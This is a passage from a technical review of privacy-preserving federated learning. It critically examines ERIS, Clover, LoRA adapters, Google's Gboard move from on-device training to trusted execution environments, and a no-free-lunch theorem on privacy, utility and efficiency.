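The ERIS evaluation includes one attack that adapts to the defence, tested on ImageNet photographs. The attack scored 0.666 without any defence, 0.665 against two aggregators, and 0.690 against 50 aggregators with compression, while random gradients gave 0.812. These results don't support the claim that two aggregators are enough, but they don't prove that ERIS is unsafe either, because the attack did poorly even on undefended gradients.

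### Whether the comparison was fair

The alternatives to ERIS could probably have done better. Every method ran for only as many rounds as plain federated averaging needed, which penalises methods that learn more slowly because of noise. Local differential privacy is also the least accurate way to add noise, especially with so few clients. The experiments did not test secure aggregation, which would have kept the accuracy of federated averaging and hidden individual updates entirely. Fenoglio and colleagues suggest running secure aggregation within each shard.

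Some of the reported settings cannot be right. In the tests that compare strengths of protection, accuracy under local differential privacy fell from 30.9% to 13.3% as the stated ε rose from 0.001 to 1. Accuracy should have risen, since a larger ε requires less noise. The numbers would make sense if "ε" were a noise multiplier. For the news summaries, the main results list a score of 24.7 for a pruning defence at all three settings, but the detailed results average 30.8 for the mildest setting.

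### Where the traffic goes

In the largest test, ten clients fine-tuned all 1.3 billion weights of the language model GPT-Neo. Fenoglio and colleagues report that compressed ERIS reduced each client's upload from 5.2 gigabytes to 46.8 megabytes and the minimum time per round from 5,200 seconds to 236.

The upload figure covers only what a client sends in its role as a client. All ten clients were also aggregators, and each had to send its finished part of the model, uncompressed, to the nine others. This adds 4.68 gigabytes, so the total upload falls by only about 9%.

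The time saving depends on the assumption that the federated averaging server has the same connection as each client, 20 megabytes per second, and handles all ten updates through it. With a server connection ten times faster, federated averaging would take 520 seconds, compared with 468 for uncompressed ERIS. SoteriaFL, an older method that compresses updates and sends them to a central server, would take 273 seconds, compared with 236 for compressed ERIS. ERIS therefore helps mainly where no well-connected server exists.

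It is also poorly suited to phones. In the running example with 50 aggregators and 1% of the coordinates sent, a phone uploads only 40 kilobytes as a client. A phone that serves as an aggregator must send 80 kilobytes of model to each of 10,000 others, or 800 megabytes, which takes over 13 minutes at 1 megabyte per second. If all 10,000 phones were aggregators, each would send only about 4 megabytes in this role but would have to connect to every other phone.

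### How Clover hides the largest coordinates

Random selection treats important and unimportant coordinates alike. Clover instead uses top-k sparsification, in which each client sends only the k largest coordinates of its update, often less than 1% of them. Ordinary masks fail here because different clients choose different coordinates. The choice also depends on the client's data, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the positions alone revealed the labels of a client's training examples. Clover therefore hides both values and positions.

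A client first moves its k values to the front of the list, followed by zeros. To let the servers move the values back without revealing their original positions, it splits the rearrangement into three steps and gives each server only two of the steps.

Suppose the update is (0, 7, 0, 0, −2). The client rewrites it as (7, −2, 0, 0, 0), so the 7 has to return to position 2 and the −2 to position 5. The three steps might move them as follows.

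| Value | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| −2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Steps 2 and 3 are random shuffles of the whole list, which the servers can generate from short seeds. The client chooses step 1 so that the three steps together produce the right result, and it needs to send only the destinations of the k values, here 4 and 1. A server that doesn't know one of the steps cannot tell where the values end up.

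A full round works like this:

1. Each client trains on its data, keeps the k largest coordinates of its update and clips the result to length S.
2. It splits each value into three random numbers that add up to it modulo a large prime. Each server gets two of the three.
3. It also gives each server two of the three shuffling steps.
4. The servers add zeros in the same split form and carry out the steps in turn. The two servers that know a step apply it to their numbers, mix in fresh randomness that adds up to zero and pass the result to the third.
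5. The servers add up the numbers from all clients. They now hold the sum of the updates, still in split form.
6. Each server draws discrete Gaussian noise for every coordinate and adds it in split form.
7. The servers reveal the noisy sum and update the model.

Each of the three servers adds noise with half the variance needed for the guarantee. A curious server can subtract its own noise, but the noise from the other two is still sufficient. People outside see a result that includes all three servers' noise, so the noise variance is 50% higher than under central differential privacy. In the running example, this raises the squared error from 0.14 to 0.21.

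### What Clover guarantees

Clover provides differential privacy for whole clients. If a fraction q of the clients takes part in each of T rounds, Xu and colleagues prove (ε, δ)-differential privacy for noise multipliers z that satisfy

z² ≥ 14q²T·ln(1/δ)/ε² + 7q²T/ε,

as long as ε is below 2·ln(1/δ). The factor q² comes from amplification by subsampling.

As with the discrete Gaussian mechanism, this amplification does not work against the servers, which can identify the clients that took part. In the tests on handwritten digits, 10 of 100 clients took part in each of 90 rounds, so a typical client took part in nine. The noise multiplier was 0.8 and the stated ε was 6.59. Without the amplification, Balle and Wang's exact condition gives an ε of about 15 against a server.

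The tests also used δ = 0.01, which is too large for 100 clients. A system that picked one client at random and published all of that client's data would satisfy that δ, even with ε = 0.

Clover fully protects individual updates against a single server, but two colluding servers could read every update because together they hold all the numbers and all the shuffling steps. ERIS instead loses its protection gradually as more aggregators collude.

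One server may also be malicious. Xu and colleagues add a checksum to detect incorrect shuffling and a statistical test to check that the noise follows the correct distribution. At their 5% significance level, each test would reject an honest server's noise one time in twenty. With three servers to test, about one round in seven would fail even if every server were honest, so a real system would need a stricter threshold or a way to repeat the step.

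The test also doesn't check the order of the values, so a malicious server could draw its noise honestly and then rearrange it to push the model in a chosen direction. In the settings for handwritten digits, one server's noise is about 370 times as long as a client's clipped update, so this attack could do a lot of damage to the model. It would not harm the clients' privacy, because the two honest servers add enough noise for the privacy guarantee.

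### Clover's accuracy and cost

Xu and colleagues compared Clover with three other private methods on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. They divided the data evenly and at random among the clients, which makes learning easier than it is in most real situations. On the digits, Clover reached about 97% accuracy while sending 0.5% of the coordinates, similar to central differential privacy without compression. FedSMP, in which the server picks the same random coordinates for every client, reached about 80%. A method based on local differential privacy reached about 70%, with a total ε of 10,000.

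FedSMP sent as many coordinates as Clover, but its coordinates need fewer bits. A Clover client sends eight 61-bit numbers, or about 488 bits, to hide each value and its position. FedSMP's clients all share the same coordinates, so ordinary secure aggregation would need about 30 bits per value in the running example. FedSMP could therefore send about sixteen times as many coordinates for the same upload. It also ran with Clover's learning rate and clipping length, although a random 0.5% of an update is usually much shorter than the largest 0.5%. These choices probably explain some of the gap in accuracy.

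In the running example, sending 0.5% of the coordinates takes about 305 kilobytes, compared with 4 megabytes for the full update. Without any protection, the same coordinates and their positions would take 33 kilobytes. PREAMBLE, Apple's two-server system, sends random blocks and needs about 230 kilobytes in this example.

Most of Clover's communication takes place between the servers, which have to shuffle a full-length list for every client. With protection against a malicious server, each server exchanged 5.2 gigabytes per round for ten clients and a model with 11 million weights, and the servers took 11 minutes over a simulated 100-megabit connection. If this traffic grows in proportion to the number of clients and weights, each server in the running example would exchange about 465 gigabytes per round. The phones' combined upload would fall from 40 gigabytes to about 3.

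Xu and colleagues ran no attacks on Clover. A failed attack would add little to a proof, but this proof is less informative than it could be because its δ is weak.

Sparsification does not reduce the noise in Clover. The servers don't know which coordinates the clients sent, so they have to add noise to every coordinate. When Xu and colleagues averaged simulated vectors, the error stayed almost the same whether clients sent 0.1% or 5% of the coordinates. To reduce the noise as well as the traffic, clients have to train or share something with fewer coordinates in the first place.

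### Sharing predictions or synthetic data

Instead of sharing weights, clients can run their models on a common set of public images and send only the predictions, a list of scores for each image. Each client then trains its own model to match the average of these predictions. Alternatively, clients can create and share synthetic examples that resemble their data.

In 2023, Shao and colleagues compared these options with sharing weights. Ten simulated clients trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with the classes distributed very unevenly among them. Three methods shared weights, one of which rounded each weight to four bits. Three shared predictions, two shared synthetic data, and one shared both weights and blended images.

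In the one of these methods with the smallest messages, each client sends its average prediction for each class. With ten classes and ten scores per prediction, that is 100 numbers, or 400 bytes, while the network has over a million weights. If 10,000 clients each clipped their 100 numbers, taken as a vector, to length 1, central noise at ε = 1 would cause a squared error of 0.000014, compared with 0.14 for a million coordinates.

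However, a model cannot learn much from 100 numbers. Shao and colleagues note that sharing predictions may not achieve the desired accuracy, especially when the clients' data differ greatly. The public images also have to be suitable. For house numbers, the researchers used handwritten digits, which at least show the same ten classes. Synthetic data are more useful the more closely they resemble the originals, but they also reveal more.

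An attacker who sees only predictions cannot use gradient inversion, but can still attempt membership inference. Shao and colleagues tested this attack on two of the methods that share predictions. For methods that share class averages or synthetic data, they knew of no published attack, so they assumed an attacker could only guess at random. They therefore credited these methods with privacy that nobody had measured.

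### Low-rank adapters

The usual way to train fewer numbers in a large language model is LoRA, which the clients in *MineGrad* used. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model uses W + BA. The rank is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. At rank 4, clients train and send 96 times fewer numbers for the 768 × 768 matrix in the earlier example.

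This reduces traffic and noise by the same factor, because each coordinate needs as much noise as before but there are fewer coordinates. If adapters reduced the running example's million coordinates 96-fold, each phone would send 42 kilobytes, and the squared error under central noise would fall from 0.14 to about 0.0015. The comparison assumes the same clipping length suits the adapters.

Adapters also work well with secure aggregation. All clients send the same coordinates, so there are no positions to hide and the masks cancel as usual. However, the keys and shares do not shrink. Even with SecAgg+, they take about half a million bits per phone in the running example, more than the adapters themselves.

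Savings are greater for larger models. GPT-Neo has 24 layers and matrices with 2,048 rows and columns. With rank-4 adapters on two matrices in each layer, a client would train 786,432 numbers.

| What ten clients exchange | Upload per client | Download per client |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, through a server | 5.2 GB | 5.2 GB |
| All weights, compressed ERIS | 4.73 GB, including its work as an aggregator | 4.73 GB |
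| Rank-4 adapters, through a server | 3.1 MB | 3.1 MB |

Fenoglio and colleagues did not include adapters in their comparison. They argue that training all the weights often gives better results. That is a reason to accept more traffic for some tasks, but here training all the weights takes more than a thousand times as much traffic as training adapters.

Averaging the adapters introduces an error of its own. The server averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately, and the product of these two averages can differ from the average of the clients' products. If one client has B = A = 1 and another has B = A = 3, their products are 1 and 9, which average 5. The averaged matrices are both 2, so their product is 4. Secure aggregation makes this error difficult to correct because it hides each client's matrices from the server.

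Noise causes a similar problem. If the server adds noise E to B and F to A, the model uses

(B + E)(A + F) = BA + EA + BF + EF.

The last term is noise multiplied by noise, so it grows with the square of the noise level and can dominate when privacy is strong. Clients can avoid both problems by fixing A at random values and training only B. The product then depends linearly on what they send, and the number of coordinates halves again, although the model can learn less.

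Adapters provide no privacy by themselves. The attack in *MineGrad* still worked at rank 4, so clients need secure aggregation, noise or both. Adapters also don't make strong privacy possible for small groups. If ten clients trained the GPT-Neo adapters above with ε = 1 for whole clients, central noise would give the average a squared error of over 100,000. Reducing that error to 0.14 would take almost 9,000 clients. Ten hospitals or banks would have to settle for protecting individual records rather than whole clients, as Roth and colleagues did for payments.

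## Gboard's move from phone-side training to trusted hardware

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, uses small language models to suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank possible corrections. For years, phones trained these models and sent the updates to Google. Google has now moved the training into trusted execution environments (TEEs) on its servers. Each phone uploads encrypted training data once, and training needs much less noise for the same privacy guarantee, but users have to trust the chips in those servers with their raw text.

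### The older system

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes training on phones, with at least 6,500 taking part in each round. The models had 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, and the server added central noise with a multiplier of 7. Large cohorts allow more noise. A run with 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7 reached about the same quality as one with 500 phones and a multiplier of 0.54, and the thirteenfold increase in noise protects each phone much better.

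Google's server could not use amplification by subsampling, because it had to take whichever phones were available rather than pick them at random. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) introduced DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), an algorithm that works whatever order the clients arrive in. It correlates the noise across rounds so that some of it cancels out.

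### How correlated noise works

After t rounds, the model is the starting model plus the sum of t updates, so the noise in that sum matters more than the noise in any one round. If the noise is independent across rounds, its variance in the sum is t times that of a single round.

DP-FTRL originally used tree aggregation. The server adds noise to the sum of the updates from every round, every pair of rounds, every group of four and so on, and adds up a few of these blocks to get each running total. For example, the total after seven rounds combines the blocks for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7. In a run of 2,048 rounds, each update is part of 12 blocks, so every block needs 12 times the basic noise variance if each phone takes part once. A running total needs at most 11 blocks, so its noise variance is at most 132 times the basic amount, compared with up to 2,048 times for independent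 noise.

Newer versions subtract earlier noise directly. For example, if the server draws fresh noise each round and subtracts half of the total noise it added in the previous round, then over many rounds each draw enters the running total with a weight of about 2/3. This reduces the variance of the running total to about 4/9 of what it would be without the subtraction.

Part of this gain is lost because an observer can add half of one round's result to the next round's result. The carried-over noise cancels, and the sum contains the new updates in full and the previous ones at half strength. Since each update counts once in full and once at half strength, its squared influence rises from 1 to 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, and the noise variance has to rise by 25% to compensate. The noise in the running total still has only 4/9 × 1.25 = 56% of the variance it would have with independent noise.

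### Why participation limits set the noise

A phone that takes part twice in this example has a squared influence of 2.5 if the two rounds are well apart. If they are consecutive, the echo of the first update coincides with the second, and the influence is 1² + 1.5² + 0.5² = 3.5. The guarantee therefore depends both on how often a phone takes part and on the gap between its rounds. In general,

ρ = ‖Cu‖² / (2z²),

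where z is the noise multiplier, u has a 1 for each round in which the phone takes part and a 0 for the others, and the matrix C describes the echoes. In the example, C has ones on its diagonal and halves just below it. The matrices that Google uses have echoes lasting much longer, so gaps of hundreds of rounds make a difference.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues controlled the gap with a timer on each phone that kept it out of training for several days after it took part. In Spain, lengthening the timer from one day to six raised the smallest gap from 313 rounds to 526 and helped lower ρ from 0.81 to 0.35. The table shows some of their next-word models, all with a noise multiplier of 7.

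| Language and country | Estimated devices | Rounds | Most participations | Smallest gap in rounds | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 54 | 1.86 |
| German, Germany | 3.24 million | 930 | 4 | 212 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 3 | 526 | 0.35 |
| English, India | 7.72 million | 1,290 | 6 | 170 | 1.14 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 0.45 |

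Small populations get weaker privacy guarantees because the same phones have to return sooner. Timers are also a poor way to control how many rounds pass before a phone returns. In India, with 7.72 million devices and 6,500 per round, that gap could have been almost 1,200 rounds, seven times what it was.

Better noise patterns also helped. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) introduced a version called BLT (buffered linear Toeplitz), which keeps about four decaying totals of past noise and subtracts a weighted mixture of them. It needs memory for about four copies of the model, compared with 11 for tree aggregation and hundreds for the matrices that add the least noise. For the Indonesian model, replacing tree aggregation with BLT lowered ρ from 0.94 to 0.20 at about the same accuracy and with nearly the same participation pattern. By May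 2025, Google had replaced all of Gboard's federated language models with differentially private ones.

### Why correlated noise is awkward to hide from the server

Users still had to trust Google to run its server honestly. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, explain that Google relied on access controls, code reviews and a rule against logging individual updates. It also used secure aggregation for some models, which made training notably slower. Even with secure aggregation, the server received the exact sum of each round's updates before adding the correlated noise.

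Phones can each generate a small share of independent noise, as in the discrete Gaussian mechanism. With correlated noise, they would also have to subtract part of the noise from earlier rounds. But the phones that generated that noise have gone offline by then, and the server must not know the noise because it could then remove it.

Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Stateful Aggregation*, solve this by letting the server store totals that it cannot read:

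1. Each phone in the first cohort picks a random secret. The sum of the secrets is a master key that nobody knows.
2. Each phone encrypts its clipped update with its own secret. The server adds up the results, which gives an encryption of the cohort's total under the master key, and stores it.
3. Each phone splits its secret into random pieces and sends them to phones in the next cohort, which add up the pieces they receive. The new secrets have the same sum as the old ones.
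4. To release a result, the server combines the stored totals with encrypted fresh noise from the phones. In the example above, it would take the current total plus half of the previous one. The phones jointly decrypt this combination and nothing else.
5. The server subtracts half of its previous noisy result, which leaves the current total with correlated noise.

Ball and colleagues calculate that encryption makes uploads 1.7 to 2.9 times larger for 1,000 rounds of 16-bit values, with vectors of 100,000 to ten million entries and 1,000 to 100,000 clients. In the running example, each phone's upload would be 3.5 to 6 megabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for an unprotected update at full precision. Additional shares protect against dropouts.

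The scheme has other drawbacks. Each cohort needs the public keys of the next two, so the server has to schedule phones in advance. The proof covers only semi-honest attackers, and the scheme does not combine easily with BLT.

### Sending the data once

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Google has put into production instead. The system builds on a design that Google had already used to compute statistics, described in *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024).

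The system runs on AMD and Intel processors with built-in TEEs. *SNPGuard* (2024) explains AMD's version. The processor encrypts the memory of each protected virtual machine with a separate key, so that even a server administrator should be unable to read it. The chip also derives a key from a unique secret it contains and uses that key to sign attestation reports. Each report includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software in the virtual machine, so anyone who trusts AMD can check which program is running.

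A training run goes like this:

1. Developers write the training program in Python. Google publishes it in a transparency log, a public record that outsiders can monitor, along with the hashes of the software that will run it. Together these form the access policy.
2. A phone fetches a public key from Google's key management service, which itself runs in TEEs. The phone checks that both the service's software and the access policy appear in the log.
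3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties the encrypted data to the policy and uploads it. Its work is then done.
4. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the program in a TEE. The key service checks the attestation report and hands over the decryption keys only if the software matches the policy.
5. This TEE checks a group of other TEEs and divides the work among them. Google's experiments used as few as 14 machines.
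6. The program computes and clips the updates, adds correlated noise and releases only the noisy models.

The log prevents Google from showing different policies to different phones. It also lets people inspect the programs without owning a participating phone. They can rebuild the surrounding software from its public source code and compare the hashes.

Google must also be unable to run the same round many times and average out the noise, so the key service records what the program has released. If a program that releases a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it can restart from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that the service keeps these records in the same database as the decryption keys, so wiping the records would also wipe the keys needed to read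 the data.

Fake devices are less of a threat to privacy here than in secure aggregation. The program adds the full central noise, so the guarantee holds for an honest phone even if every other upload is fake.

The design requires raw data because each update depends on the current model, so a phone cannot compute its updates in advance. With the data already on the server, the program can use every upload equally often and space its uses as far apart as possible. In Meta's Papaya system, phones compute the updates and TEEs only combine them, so the phones still have to take part during training.

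### What Google gained

For a Japanese model, 35.5 million devices were available at some point during the old system's 38 days of training, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Most of the available devices that did not upload had no suitable data.

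Both runs were set up for 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices, or 19.5 million contributions per run. That is an average of 2.3 contributions per participating device in the old system and 1.1 in the new one.

For an English model, Daly and colleagues compare the two systems after 5,000 rounds, again with 6,500 devices per round.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most participations per device | 8 | 3 |
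| Smallest gap in rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The required noise variance falls by a factor of 3.4. Fewer participations account for a factor of about 2.7, and the wider gaps and a better-matched noise pattern account for the rest. The multiplier of 9.54 is a calculated requirement, but the old system ran with 7.38, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.39 at that point.

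Google also tested an English model on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The new model had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in use, after adjusting for the type of noise. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these values correspond to an ε of roughly 4.1 and 7.5. Typing speed and the share of words that users changed stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

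This is good evidence that the new system offers more privacy at equal quality. Daly and colleagues also claim better accuracy in the abstract, but the live test shows only that typing got no worse. They tried a single configuration per model, so other configurations might do better. Google can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses. Hiding this would allow amplification by subsampling and lower ρ further.

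### How much the phones send

Daly and colleagues do not report how many bytes phones send, but a rough estimate suggests large savings. An uncompressed update to a model with 6.4 million weights takes 25.6 megabytes, so a phone that took part eight times would upload about 205 megabytes and download the same amount. Ten thousand typed words take about 60 kilobytes, and the phone sends them once. In the running example, a phone would send 60 kilobytes instead of a 4-megabyte update, and the squared error would be 0.14, the same as with central noise.

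The saving depends on the type of data. A single phone photograph can take several megabytes, so for image models the uploaded data could be larger than a model update.

### Objections and Google's replies

Federated learning began as a way to keep raw data on the device, which the new system no longer does. Daly and colleagues recount that Google's researchers proposed a different definition in 2024. It requires that clients control their data, the programs that may use it and how those programs anonymise the results, wherever the computation takes place.

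The reply is partly persuasive, because updates can reveal the text behind them, so users of the old system also had to trust the server and could not check what it did. But a failure could now do more damage, because the new server stores encrypted text from millions of devices for days or weeks, whereas the old one combined updates immediately. Anyone who broke the TEEs in that time could read the text without gradient inversion. The decryption keys expire, after 30 days in one of Google's examples, but Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify this.

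TEEs can also leak information through side channels. The operator cannot read the encrypted memory but can observe how long operations take, how large the encrypted files are and which parts of memory a program uses. *SEV-Step* (2023) showed that an attacker who controls the server can pause an AMD-protected virtual machine after every instruction, which makes these observations much more precise. The researchers used this to attack the disk encryption of a Linux system. Differential privacy does not prevent these leaks, because it protects only what the program releases.

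Google has not solved this problem. Eichner and colleagues excluded side channels, processor flaws and physical attacks from the scope of their first design, and Cheu and colleagues still described work on side channels as ongoing in 2025. Leaving out physical attacks is a serious limitation because Google runs the servers, and the system is supposed to keep Google from seeing the data on them.

Users also have to trust the chip makers. Cheu and colleagues assume that AMD and Intel do not collude with Google. Eichner and colleagues argue that this spreads the trust, since the data stay private if either the hardware works as promised or the operator is honest. Hardware sometimes fails, however. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server chips. Eichner and colleagues suggest combining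 TEEs with secure multiparty computation so that one broken chip would not expose the data, but they leave this for future work.

The transparency log helps only if someone reads it. A phone checks that the access policy is public, but it cannot determine whether the program adds enough noise. Auditors could discover a faulty program, but perhaps only after millions of phones had uploaded their data.

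### Certifying private training elsewhere

Researchers outside Google have also looked for ways to prove that a company adds the noise it promises. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that noise makes models worse, so companies have a reason to reduce or omit it. Cryptographic proofs of correct training can slow training more than a thousandfold, even for a model with ten million parameters. Training language models entirely inside TEEs on ordinary processors took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as private training on graphics processors.

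Ge and colleagues therefore split the work. An untrusted graphics processor computes, clips and adds up the gradients, while a TEE stores the model, generates the noise and recomputes randomly chosen steps to catch cheating. This increases the training time for language models by only 4.4% to 14.9%.

Random checks catch frequent cheating but can miss rare cases. If the TEE checked 5% of the steps, for example, a company that forged 50 of them would have about an 8% chance of escaping detection. In the experiments, forging fewer than 50 steps, at most 1% of the run, brought little or no gain in quality and no measurable extra leakage. Ge and colleagues do not claim that this holds for every attack.

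The method suits a company that already holds the data and has to convince a regulator. It would not work for Gboard, because the graphics processor handles the training data unencrypted. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) also uses trusted execution to make claims about federated training verifiable.

In 2024, Daly, Eichner and colleagues hoped that TEEs would extend federated learning to large language models. So far, Google has trained models with at most ten million parameters in the new system. Daly, Xiao and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors, which would also have to offer TEE protection. According to Ge and colleagues, only the newest platforms, such as NVIDIA's B200, fully support such protection. The previous generation has to pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training considerably.

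## A theorem that no method can excel on all three

Gboard's new system requires users to trust the chips, and the other defences also give something up. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022) offer a mathematical reason in *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning*, where they prove that a weighted sum of privacy leakage, utility loss and efficiency reduction cannot fall below a certain constant. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem and claim it only "in certain scenarios", which are narrower than the phrase suggests.

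### How the theorem measures the three costs

The attacker is semi-honest and assigns a probability to every dataset that a client might hold. The theorem compares three versions of these beliefs: B, before the attacker sees anything; O, after it sees the client's bare update; and A, after it sees the protected update instead. The three costs are:

- **Privacy leakage**, ε_p = √JS(A, B), averaged over the clients. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and at most ln 2, so the leakage lies between 0 and 0.83.
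- **Utility loss**, ε_u, the expected utility of the final model without protection minus its expected utility with protection. Utility can be test accuracy.
- **Efficiency reduction**, ε_e, the expected cost of sending a protected message minus that of a bare one, for instance in bits.

None of these is the ε of differential privacy. The theorem states that

ε_p + (C_d/2)·ε_u + (C_x/2)·ε_e ≥ C₁,

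where C_d = γ(e^(2ξ) − 1)/(4Δ) and C_x = (e^(2ξ) − 1)/(2ΞΓ). C₁ is the average of √JS(O, B), which is what the clients would leak without any protection. The number ξ is the largest change, on a logarithmic scale, that any message can make to the probability of any dataset.

The other constants depend on distortion, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The constant γ is the average distortion of the clients' messages divided by the distortion of the final model.

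Δ, Ξ and Γ come from two assumptions. The first is that, for some Δ above zero, the chance of a protected model coming within Δ of the best possible utility is at most half the model's distortion. The second is that protected messages have a higher communication cost than unprotected ones with high probability. Ξ and Γ describe how much higher the cost is and how reliably it is higher.

### Why hiding data has to cost something

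The proof links all three costs to distortion:

1. √JS obeys the triangle inequality, like an ordinary distance. The distance from O to B is therefore at most the distance from A to B, which is the leakage, plus the distance from A to O.
2. If protection barely changes the distribution of messages, it barely changes the attacker's beliefs. The distance from A to O is at most C₂ = (e^(2ξ) − 1)/2 times the distortion, so the leakage is at least C₁ − C₂ × distortion.
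3. By the first assumption, the utility loss is at least Δ/2 times the distortion of the final model.
4. By the second assumption, the efficiency reduction is at least ΞΓ times the distortion of the messages.
5. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives ε_p + C_d·ε_u ≥ C₁. Combining steps 2 and 4 gives ε_p + C_x·ε_e ≥ C₁. The theorem is the average of the two inequalities.

The first three steps come from *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which proved the two-way inequality for privacy and utility. Adding efficiency makes the result look more general, but the combined result averages two inequalities and is therefore weaker than the two stated separately. If both assumptions hold, a method that leaks less than C₁ must lose utility as well as efficiency.

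The constant C_d also appears to be wrong in both papers. Steps 2 and 3 give a value four times as large, which weakens the bound but does not change its form.

### Noise, compression, encryption and secret sharing

Zhang, Kang and colleagues calculate the distortion for four kinds of protection. In the table, h stands for min(1, σ²·√(Σᵢ 1/σᵢ⁴)), where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i without that noise.

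| Protection | Distortion of a message | Utility loss | Efficiency reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Between h/100 and 3h/2 | At least Δh/200 | At least ΞΓh/100 |
| Compression that keeps coordinate i with probability pᵢ | 1 − Πpᵢ | At least Δ/2 × distortion | At least ΞΓ × distortion |
| Paillier encryption | Almost 1 | 0 | At least ΞΓ × distortion |
| Secret sharing | Almost 1 for wide random shares | 0 | No bound |

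The theorem does not cover the last two rows. Clients that hold the key, or servers that combine their shares, recover exactly the same model, so the first assumption fails, as Zhang, Kang and colleagues state. In the earlier paper, Zhang, Gu and colleagues instead judged utility from the position of a server without the key. An encrypted model is useless to that server, so they found a large utility loss. But in the hospital systems that use encryption, the server never needs the model.

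Compression fails the second assumption if communication cost is measured in bits sent. The table gives a positive efficiency reduction for a client that leaves out coordinates, even though that client sends fewer bits. Fixed-length Paillier ciphertexts also fail the assumption, because Ξ is positive only if some protected message takes fewer bits than the largest unprotected one. When every ciphertext takes 4,096 bits and every unprotected value takes 32, Ξ is zero, so the formula gives no positive lower bound on the efficiency reduction even though encryption makes each value 128 times as large.

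The remaining method, adding noise, normally leaves the number of bits per coordinate unchanged. But it can lengthen messages that clients compress losslessly, because random digits don't compress. The three-way theorem therefore applies to at most one of the four methods in its table, and only when messages are compressed this way.

### How little the bound rules out

Suppose a server knows that a client holds one of 1,000 equally likely photographs. The bare update makes it 99.9% sure of the right one, and it spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over the others. Then C₁ is 0.83, ξ is 6.9 and C₂ is about 499,000, so step 2 becomes

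leakage ≥ 0.83 − 499,000 × distortion.

If a client sent random numbers instead of its update once in 600,000 rounds, this bound would fall to zero, even though the server would still recognise the photograph almost every time. The bound also gets weaker as the attack on bare updates gets better. If the server could rule out even one photograph completely, ξ would be infinite and the theorem would give no useful bound.

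Models with many coordinates cause a similar problem. In the running example, suppose each coordinate naturally varies by 0.001. Noise of only 0.00003 per coordinate raises h to its maximum of 1, and the lower bound on leakage drops below zero. Under differential privacy, that much noise on a single update gives ρ of about 500 million, compared with the 0.036 needed for ε = 1. Leaving out one coordinate in 10,000 also counts as almost total distortion, yet Yue and colleagues reconstructed photographs from updates with 95% of the entries missing.

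A more basic objection concerns the first assumption. Distortion never exceeds 1, so this assumption allows at most half of the protected models to come within Δ of the best possible utility, which the proof assumes training without protection always reaches. The rest fall short by more than Δ, so the average utility loss is at least Δ/2 even without considering privacy.

In the photograph example with γ = 1, a loss of Δ/2 makes the utility term of the three-way inequality at least 62,000, even with the smaller C_d printed in the paper. The right-hand side is 0.83, so the inequality would hold even if nothing leaked, and it places no limit on how private the method can be. The same is true for other plausible values of γ. Zhang, Gu and colleagues put γ between 1/150 and 150 for Gaussian noise, and the term is still over 400 at 1/150.

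The idea behind the theorem is sound. Noise and pruning alter the same numbers that the server averages, so a change large enough to hide the data from the server may also damage the model. Encryption avoids this because the server that sees the messages is not the party that uses the model. But the theorem does not rule out a method with low leakage, a small loss of accuracy and moderate extra traffic. It would exclude only values below a threshold, which is too low to matter in the photograph example.

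The theorem also doesn't conflict with the schemes said to break the trilemma, since those still lose accuracy as privacy gets stronger. Chen, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' bound on secure aggregation is more informative than the theorem because designers can use it to calculate how many bits are required.

### What the leakage measure misses

Bayesian leakage is an average, like the mutual information bounds for secure aggregation and ERIS, so it can be low even when one client's data leaks completely. If one of 10,000 clients exposed its photograph as in the example and the others revealed nothing, the average leakage would be 0.00008.

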